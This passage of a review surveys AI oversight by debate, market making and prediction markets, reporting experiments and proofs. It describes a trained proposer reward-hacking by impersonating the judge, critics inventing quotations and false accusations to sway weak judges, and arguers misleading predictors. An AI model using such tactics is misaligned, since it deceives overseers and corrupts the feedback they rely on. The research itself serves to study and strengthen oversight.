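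Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly stopped checking. Under consultancy, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Once a critic joined, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and usually summarised what each side had said. The judges that benefited kept checking at least 90% of the time.

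Five pairs are too few to confirm this explanation. Both parts of the condition failed on the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would stop debate from helping. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening speeches reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that they largely adopted its opinion. Relying on the critic works if it is honest. In this experiment the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been rewarded in training for winning, so the results show more about whether a second opinion helps than about whether an opponent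 does.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, in up to 100 words.

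The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison between the two methods is uncertain. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the 9-point gap in final accuracy a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also began 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

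Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful sign of their accuracy. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could use just these confident verdicts as rewards, but they made up only about 28% of all verdicts.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so debate gave them little new information.

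The researchers therefore also told some models to hold the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. These models may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so the result is weaker evidence of how debate changes a model's own mistakes. Carro and colleagues also note that people and models differ in more than ability, so their results don't show that weaker judges generally do worse.

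### What happens as models get stronger

If stronger debaters simply became better at misleading judges, debate would fail when developers needed it most. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer has a rating of G and the AI it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

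1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by a public chatbot ranking. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, probably because a capable model argues better for both sides and its extra skill largely cancels out. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with general ability.

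Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work through a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each had an 80% chance of success would all succeed only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success with debate and 9% to 14% with the other three games they tested, which included finding hidden backdoors in computer code.

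Debate did best, but it still failed almost half the time, so it would not be safe to rely on alone. Engels and colleagues add that the chance of success falls further when the strongest model is more capable. They also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Training had not rewarded these debaters for winning, so the flat trend in their success may not hold once it does.

### Training models by debate

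The experiments above used ready-made models that were instructed to debate. Training gives debaters many more chances to discover what sways the judge. An early attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, a gain of 4 percentage points in judge accuracy. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead a model to choose true answers.

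Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers, but used them only to measure the results.

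Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

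With a critic, the impersonation did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The stability is more valuable than the extra 2 points because, on questions without known answers, developers could not see accuracy falling and would not know when to stop training. The evidence comes from four training runs with a critic, three without one, and one with the right answers. Training with a critic took longer to reach peak accuracy.

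Two simpler remedies did worse than using no remedy. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. A critic alone then protected the judge less well, but letting the proposer rebut the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but they may matter more when training has taught the critic to mislead and the judge is too weak to notice.

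In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, because right answers won more often. This is mildly encouraging, but an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model learned in earlier training.

### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training with a method that takes less compute. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model acted as judge and scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer always submitted the highest-scoring of several solutions, since training also favours whatever the judge scores highly.

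On programming problems, selecting the proposals the judge rated highest, without a critic, made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference, so an untrained critic seemed to be enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic was no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer.

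The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes. Choosing among 50 solutions finds only tricks the model already uses, while a long training run can develop new ones that a fixed critic never learns to expose. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, and its researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies rewarded in theory and those the models learn in training. But they used a model with only 1 billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training. A model that small may fail because the task is too hard for it, whatever the incentives.

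### How debaters exploit the judge

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early runs, it soon learned to win almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that, without such limits, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

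Limits on length did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded, as instructed, that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

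The proposer can improve even when the critic behaves this way. Suppose a critic attacks every solution and lowers each one's reward by 0.3. If training compares the proposer's attempts with one another, as GRPO does, the best attempt still ranks highest. Kenton and colleagues found that the proposer became about as accurate against a critic instructed to mislead as against an ordinary one, although the judge's verdicts got worse. They report that in a similar project, accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

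A developer who uses debate to get a model that proposes better data filters might tolerate a critic that exaggerates, as long as good proposals still win more often than bad ones. But if a critic can talk the judge out of a true claim, the developer can't rely on the verdict to settle whether a particular filter will work.

A critic that can tell when a solution is wrong may also struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's votes were too inconsistent or that it changed them too rarely.

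Certified quotations stop a debater from inventing evidence. For the data filter, software could confirm that the filter did remove the text the critic quotes, but the critic could still choose an unrepresentative example.

Another defence is to use several judges, so that a debater has to mislead most of them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote of human judges was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Panels of models did not improve significantly, and seven judges did no better than three. When copies of one model had to reach a consensus as a panel, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies of a model are likely to share weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one will often mislead the others.

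### Questions without known answers

Debate would be most useful on questions that nobody can check, but researchers have tested it almost entirely on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in subjective areas than in maths. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could help there by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a flaw in an experiment's design, but they did not test this. None of these projects used human judges to train the debaters.

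None of these studies had AIs debate the result of an experiment that nobody had run yet, either. Engineers could try this with data filters that have already been tested, provided the debaters had no access to the results. Before and after each debate, they would record the judge's probability that the filter worked. They would also record the critic's probability, then compare the Brier scores of all three sets of forecasts. If the critic's forecasts were no better than the judge's initial ones, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest the debate would not help.

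## Market making: predicting what a judge will conclude

In debate, the judge's verdict decides which AI wins. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a variant with no winner in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It rewards one model, the predictor, for predicting what the judge will think after hearing the arguments, and a second model, the arguer, for changing that prediction.

### The procedure

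For a yes-or-no claim, training has four steps:

1. The predictor states the probability that it expects the judge to give the claim at the end.
2. The arguer sees this prediction and offers the argument that will move it furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops moving.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

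If p(t) is the prediction in round t and p* is the judge's final probability, the rewards for that round are

predictor's reward = p* × log p(t) + (1 − p*) × log(1 − p(t))

arguer's reward = |p(t+1) − p(t)|

The predictor's reward is the log score, with the judge's opinion, p*, in place of the outcome, so the predictor does best by reporting the value it expects p* to have. After training, the developer discards the arguer and asks the predictor questions directly.

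Hubinger also gives a version for questions with many possible answers. The predictor gives each answer a probability, and its reward is the log of the probability it gave to the judge's final answer. The arguer's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Σ p(t+1, a) × log[p(t+1, a) ÷ p(t, a)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a.

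### Three rounds on the data filter

Suppose the two models consider the claim about the data filter. The arguments and probabilities in this table are invented:

| Round | Prediction | Argument offered in reply | Arguer's reward | Predictor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | The filter removes computer code that some test questions need | 0.25 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 35% | Nearly all of that code also appears elsewhere in the data | 0.40 | −0.93 |
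| 3 | 75% | A similar filter worked on a smaller model | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| End | 80% | None that would move the prediction | 0 | −0.50 |

The judge then reads the three arguments and gives the claim an 80% chance. The predictor scores worst on its 35% prediction, because it reacted to the first argument without foreseeing the reply. With enough training, it should learn to foresee such replies and predict 80% at the start. The engineers would then find out what they would think after a full discussion without holding one.

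Nobody runs the $10,000 test, and the rewards would be the same even if the filter later failed. Suppose the predictor thinks the filter has a 70% chance, for reasons it can't explain to the judge. It scores −0.53 if it reports 70%, but −0.50 if it reports the judge's 80%. The scoring rule is proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the judge's opinion of the filter, which may differ from the predictor's own.

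### The market analogy

In finance, a market maker quotes prices at which others can trade. Suppose the predictor sells contracts that pay $1 if the judge accepts the claim, at 60 cents each, and contracts that pay $1 if the judge rejects it, at 40 cents each. A trader with $60 and a good objection can buy 150 rejection contracts and then raise the objection. If the chance of acceptance falls to 35%, each rejection contract is worth 65 cents, and the trader's 150 contracts are worth $97.50.

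More generally, if the price is p and an argument can move the probability to q, each dollar the trader spends becomes worth

max[q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This grows as q moves away from p in either direction, and the arguer's reward is a simpler measure of the same distance. If the price is stable even though anyone could profit by moving it, nobody has another argument that would move it. The price therefore reflects arguments that nobody has made yet.

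A prediction market usually pays according to what happens in the world, and its prices are less reliable when traders can influence the outcome. Market making depends on traders influencing the outcome, because the outcome is the judge's opinion and the arguments are supposed to change it.

### What the scheme is supposed to improve

A debate shows the judge the best arguments for two positions, whereas the arguer in market making can argue for any position and switch sides between rounds, as it did over the data filter. Hubinger therefore expects the final opinion to reflect every convincing argument, including those that neither side of a debate would have made. The arguer also never has to defend an assigned answer that it knows is wrong. But its reward doesn't favour the truth, because once the prediction is right, the arguer can earn more only by misleading the predictor or the judge.

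The other advantage is that each argument earns its own reward. Hubinger compares his scheme to Katja Grace's older proposal to pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work, because the liar could earn more by giving out the information in small pieces. In the data filter example, presenting all three arguments together would move the prediction from 60% to 80%, for a reward of 0.20, but presenting them one at a time earned 0.70. An arguer that cares about its total reward would swing the prediction as many times as it could.

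Hubinger's solution is to make the arguer myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its next argument. A myopic arguer would still begin with the objection about computer code, which earns 0.25 by itself, but it would not hold back a stronger argument to use later. Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage, because it should be easier to check whether a model plans more than one step ahead than whether a debater plans beyond the debate. A debater already has to plan across the whole debate, and it is hard to tell whether it also plans further, for example to behave well in training so that it can misbehave afterwards. He admits that rewarding each step separately does not guarantee a myopic model, and he proposes that the judge, with the predictor's help, inspect both models for signs of longer planning.

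To discourage lies, each arguer could also question a saved copy of the one that spoke before it. An arguer that exposed a lie would move the prediction back and earn a reward. This would fail if the next arguer couldn't expose the lie, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true ones. The biases of human and model judges are as much of a problem here as in debate.

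### How much a judge can learn

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making is much weaker than debate. A judge in a debate only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but a judge in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments given. In the example of the 1,024 numbers that add up to 50,000, a debate needs ten rounds. If the arguer in market making claims that the first half adds up to 24,800, the judge has no reason to believe it and would have to see every number.

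The commenter concluded that market making can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose right answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Debate can in theory settle problems in PSPACE, a class thought to include many problems outside NP.

Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

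- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor says that the first half adds up to x and the second half to y, and x + y = z.

If the predictor gets the sum of a one-number list wrong, the arguer can earn a reward by correcting it with the first kind of argument, so the predictor learns to get all such lists right. If it then gives the wrong sum for a list of two numbers, the arguer can cite its correct answers for the two halves, and so on up to the full list. If it predicts that the 1,024 numbers add up to 50,007, the arguer points out that it gave 24,800 and 25,200 for the halves, and the judge adds the two figures. A fully trained predictor would give 50,000 immediately, and the judge would need only one addition to check it against the halves.

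By the same reasoning, Hubinger argued that market making could reach R, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a finite time. In his later proofs, reaching R requires a judge that can look things up in texts of unlimited length. He showed that without that ability, the scheme reaches at least EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. EXP includes everything in PSPACE.

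These results describe a perfectly trained predictor, and the commenter doubted that training would produce one. Until the predictor is accurate, the arguer can cite its wrong answers, and the judge, who can't check them, will reward more wrong answers. Adding up 1,024 numbers by repeatedly splitting the list in half involves 2,047 sums, including those of the one-number lists. A predictor that got each sum right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would have a 13% chance of getting them all right.

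### Circular support

The proof also requires every argument to rest on simpler claims, down to claims the judge can check. If the claims don't get simpler, two wrong answers can support each other. In the commenter's example, the arguer defends 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A judge who can follow the algebra but not check the sums would accept both, so the prediction would be stable but wrong.

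With sums, the judge can avoid this by accepting only arguments from shorter lists. A similar rule is harder to apply to claims about a data filter, because the judge can't as easily tell which of two claims is simpler. The predictor might expect the judge to accept that the filter will help because the text it removes is harmful, and to accept that the text is harmful because removing it will help. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to appear in the transcript, but in market making, half of the argument may be in the predictor's answer to another question, which the judge doesn't see.

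Hubinger replied that a judge could in principle always insist on simpler claims, and suggested sometimes training the predictor on the cited questions too. The commenter didn't think people could always insist on simpler claims in practice, but acknowledged that the problem might turn out to be minor. There are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, so the error would persist only if the predictor were wrong about all of them in the same way. Both wanted to see experiments.

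### The coin-flip example

The same commenter used coin flips to argue that the arguer may never run out of ways to earn a reward. Suppose 530 of 1,000 coins landed heads up. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only ten, one per round. The judge counts the heads he has seen and assumes half of the remaining coins are heads. Each round, the arguer reveals a coin at random. A head raises the judge's estimate by half a coin, and a tail lowers it by the same amount.

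The predictor can't predict which coins the arguer will reveal, so its prediction also moves by about half a coin every round, and the arguer always earns a reward. The predictor's best opening answer is about 500.3, because that is the judge's expected conclusion, even though the predictor can see 530 heads.

If there were time to reveal every coin, the predictor could answer 530 at once and the arguer would get no reward. The commenter thought the arguer would then do better by revealing coins only some of the time, so that the predictor couldn't tell what the judge would see. Hubinger answered that a myopic arguer would not do this, because it would choose the best next argument given the current predictor, without considering how its own habits had shaped the predictor's training.

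That answer depends on training the arguer to be myopic in exactly this sense, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably. It also doesn't help when the judge can see only ten coins. The arguer could avoid that limit by citing the predictor's counts for smaller groups, as with the sum, but only if the judge knew to accept such arguments. The commenter did not think a judge could be expected to find the right rule for every question.

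Selective evidence can also mislead the judge. In another of the commenter's examples, the arguer says it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and therefore estimates a total of 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. The arguer could earn a reward for revealing this in a later argument, but only if there is time for another round and the judge can follow the correction.

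A stable prediction may not mean that the judge has heard the arguments. One reader imagined a model telling the judge to run out of the room, after which no argument could change the judge's mind. Another asked about questions that take much longer to think through than any in training, such as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" for an educated person in 1690. Hubinger said he could not predict how the predictor would answer such questions.

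### Paying for arguments in hindsight

Many of these problems arise because the arguer earns as much for misleading the predictor as for correcting it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. One piece of evidence would raise a listener's estimate to 40%, but further context would bring it down to 20%. An AI rewarded for its immediate effect does best by leaving out the context. Under Hubinger's formula, it would earn 0.30 for the first piece alone and 0.10 for both.

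They propose waiting until all the information is in, then rewarding each piece by how much the judge now thinks it improved the decision. They describe this as generalising market making to tasks other than yes-or-no forecasts. A new copy of the model supplies each piece, and the process ends when no copy expects to gain by adding anything.

This would change the rewards for the data filter. Suppose the judge's opinion moved in step with the predictions in the table, and the log score measures each opinion against the final 80%. The first argument would lose about 0.3, because it moved the judge away from the final opinion. The second would earn about 0.4 and the third about 0.01. The total is about 0.09, the same as for presenting all three at once, so creating swings no longer increases the reward.

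In the equilibrium that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derive, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others stay silent. But this may not be the most useful information. If a true statement has a quick but misleading rebuttal, and answering the rebuttal would take more of the judge's time than the answer is worth, the first copy will leave the statement out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss is never larger than the value of the judge's time needed to defend the truth, but they have not proved it. The rewards still depend on the judge's final opinion, so a copy is rewarded for an error that the judge still believes at the end.

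### Experiments so far

Market making has had little follow-up. Its topic page on the Alignment Forum, where Hubinger published the idea, is a stub that lists three posts (*Market making (AI safety technique)*). *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project by Holmes, showed that open models could play the two roles, but he did not implement the training.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger experiment, also without training the models. They prompted 16 models to answer yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the same model then wrote a one-sentence argument meant to change that probability, and the first copy answered again. The two copies repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another,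 or until the first copy had given ten answers.

The experiment had no separate judge. The first copy stated its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's, and the researchers compared its first and last answers with the correct ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (common sense) | ETHICS (justice) |
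|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Only the Qwen3 models improved consistently. Their accuracy fell in 2 of 35 results, compared with 20 of 45 for the other two families. Some of the averages depend heavily on one model. For example, the largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three gained an average of 1 point. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

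Even the Qwen3 gains are weak evidence for market making. The final answer came several rounds of reasoning after the first, and the researchers did not test whether a model would have improved as much by simply reconsidering its answer. The prompt also told the second copy not to make anything up. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test the method against deceptive models.

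The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it gives no accuracy figures for debate and doesn't describe how the debates worked. The 8% comes from the most favourable comparison, and the paper's conclusion mentions that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its starting point. Market making may therefore have been more accurate partly because its first answers were better, and the experiment doesn't establish that it is the better method.

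## Prediction markets with AI traders

A prediction market usually pays according to what happened, unlike market making. For the data filter, the engineers could create a contract that pays $1 if the filter cuts the error rate by at least two percentage points, and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and a trader who puts it at 40% expects to gain 20 cents by selling one. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles where they balance, and people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

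This reading is approximate, because traders with more money or more appetite for risk move the price further. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that, in theoretical models, prices come close to the traders' average belief when the traders are well informed, dislike risk and face limits on their bets.

### Betting on scientific claims

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Robin Hanson, 1990) proposed prediction markets for disputed scientific questions. Hanson complained that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by pleasing their peers, whether or not their ideas prove right. Chatbots rewarded for human approval can likewise succeed by pleasing people, even when their answers are wrong.

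In one of his invented stories, a foundation that wants to know the mass of a particle called the neutrino subsidises a betting market instead of choosing a laboratory to fund. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement and finds that a high mass is very unlikely, while market prices still imply a 4% chance. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells its bets once other traders are convinced. It makes $400,000, and the foundation has paid for the answer without judging any research proposals.

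Hanson also proposed a way to handle claims that cost too much to settle relative to the amount bet on them. Suppose a market holds $10, settling it costs $5, and the traders have agreed to spend at most 10% of their money on settling. The market gambles the whole $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, the $5 fee is within the 10% limit and the claim can be settled. If it loses, every contract becomes worthless. This keeps the average reward roughly the same while most claims go untested, as does testing one claim in ten and multiplying the scores by ten.

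### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An ordinary market needs someone willing to take the other side of each bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, replaced that person with a formula. A sponsor sets an opening price, and anyone may then change it. A trader who moves the price from p to q receives

b × log(q/p) if the claim is true

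b × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative amount is a loss. This is the trader's log score minus the log score of the previous price.

Suppose the sponsor opens the data filter market at 50% with b = $100. Moving the price to 70% means buying about 85 contracts for $51.08. The trader gains $33.65 if the filter works and loses $51.08 if it fails. If the trader believes the chance is 70%, the expected profit is

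0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08 ≈ $8.2

No other price gives this trader a higher expected profit. Moving the price to 90%, for example, has an expected loss of $7.1.

The table shows what happens when two more traders change the price:

| Trader | Price change | Profit if the filter works | Profit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 70% | $33.6 | −$51.1 |
| Second | 70% to 60% | −$15.4 | $28.8 |
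| Third | 60% to 80% | $28.8 | −$69.3 |
| Total | 50% to 80% | $47.0 | −$91.6 |

The intermediate prices cancel out, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. The sponsor's largest possible loss is 100 × log 2, or about $69.30, which happens when traders push the price all the way to the right answer.

A lone forecaster who reports 70% gets the same log score whether the forecast is new or copied from someone else. In this market, a trader who agrees with a price of 70% earns nothing, because the sponsor pays only for improvements on the previous forecast.

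The scheme also works with few traders. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson describes it as an automated market maker when there are many traders and a simple scoring rule when there are few. But a small subsidy pays for little research. In the debate example, a $500 test on a small model would move the filter's chance to either 75% or 25%. If both results are equally likely and the price starts at 50%, a trader who runs the test can expect to earn 0.13 × b. To cover the $500, b would have to be about $3,800, and the sponsor could then lose about $2,650.

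The logarithmic version also helps when claims are related. A trader who knows how well small tests predict large ones can bet that the filter will pass the full test if it passes the small one. Hanson proved that such a bet doesn't change the price of the claim about the small test, and that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Markets on replications

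Hanson's idea had its best-known scientific trial in 2015. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) describes how the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues set up markets where people bet on which psychology findings would fail to replicate, meaning that researchers who repeated the experiment would not get the original result. A large project was already repeating the experiments, so Dreber's team did not have to pay for them.

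*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects of this kind, covering 103 findings. The later projects included 18 economics experiments and 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Experts traded on the findings and also answered surveys about them. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, if a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate. Only about half of findings replicate in such projects, so both methods did better than guessing. The gap between them could be due to chance. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, prices and survey answers were closely correlated, which suggests that surveying experts gives much of the benefit of a market.

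Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that only an experiment can provide real information about a hypothesis, and that few of the people betting will have run one. The replication results partly answer this objection, since experts could often tell weak findings from strong ones by reading the papers. But trading does not always make prices more accurate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the researchers set the opening prices from the original studies' p-values, a standard measure of statistical evidence. The opening prices predicted the right outcome 76% of the time, but after trading, the final prices did so only 69% of the time.

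Prediction markets on new hypotheses in a US defence research programme did poorly. A claim about an untested data filter is more like those hypotheses than like a replication, because traders have no original result to examine.

### AI agents trading real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from January to March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human help. All six lost money, with losses from 16.0% to 30.8%.

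The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month and lost only 1.1% on average. They could trade any contract on Polymarket, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list. But they traded much less on Polymarket, and one did not trade at all, so the smaller losses don't show that they chose better bets.

The results also show why traders shouldn't be judged by how often they win. On Polymarket, a version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but had a return of -1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and had a return of -0.09%. A trader who buys contracts at 90 cents has to win more than 90% of the time to make money, but one who buys at 5 cents can profit by winning 10% of the time.

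Trading decisions can matter as much as forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the same forecaster and improved the results by changing the rules for choosing and sizing bets, though the sample was modest. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replayed past markets, the small model GPT-4.1 nano traded aggressively and lost 2.77%. A simple rule based on recent price movements gained 1.67%, mostly from one volatile Bitcoin market.

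### Why accuracy and profit differ

Some AI forecasters have better scores than the market price and still lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) worked out how accuracy and profit are related in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* Let f be a trader's forecast, m the market price and t the real chance of the event. If the trader buys 2(f − m) contracts, and there are no fees and the purchase does not move the price, then

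expected profit = 2(f − m)(t − m) = [(m − t)² − (f − t)²] + (f − m)²

The part in square brackets is how much better the forecast does than the price on the Brier score. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the price. It can make up for a bad forecast, so a trader expects to profit whenever its forecast and the real chance are both above the price or both below it. Suppose the data filter contract costs 60 cents, the real chance is 70%, and a trader forecasts 95%. The forecast is less accurate than the price by 0.0525 on the Brier score, but the bonus is 0.1225, so the trader expects to gain 7 cents.

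Under Hanson's rule, exaggerating costs the trader money. If the same trader pushed the price from 60% to 95% with b = $100, the expected loss would be about $30. The price rises as the trader buys, so the last contracts cost far more than they are worth. The rising price exactly cancels the bonus for disagreement and leaves only the reward for accuracy. The largest exchanges, including Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with sellers instead, so profits there do not measure accuracy in the same way.

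Gu and colleagues tested this on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using past prices and assuming that the trades would not have moved them. One version of GPT-5.5 forecast worse than the market but still earned 16.8 cents per dollar, because the disagreement bonus added 32.2 cents while its poor forecasts cost it 15.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 forecast more accurately than the market and earned 38.9 and 29.0 cents per dollar.

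With three or more possible outcomes, an accurate forecaster can lose money by betting only on the outcome where it disagrees most with the price. In the simulation, the more accurate models earned much more by betting on every outcome, in proportion to their disagreement with the price, than by using the usual alternatives.

The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, also had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%, but the gain was 24% without its three best and three worst trades. The researchers don't treat this as evidence that it can reliably make a profit, and the sum was too small to show what would happen if large trades moved the prices.

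Profits can also come from the exchange's rules. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) traces one apparent profit to rules that kept contracts below their $1 maximum rather than to better forecasting.

### Using profit as the training reward

The projects that trained models on Polymarket questions rewarded the models with a scoring rule, usually the Brier score. A developer could reward trading profit instead, but the effect would depend on the kind of market.

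Suppose a model makes four forecasts about the data filter, each starting from the same price, and its reward is the profit under Hanson's rule. Each profit is the forecast's log score minus the log score of the starting price. Training methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which removes the starting price's score because all four forecasts share it. The model therefore learns the same thing it would have learned from the log score alone. Rewarding profit changes what the model learns only if it can choose which claims to trade on, because it then earns more by looking for claims with wrong prices.

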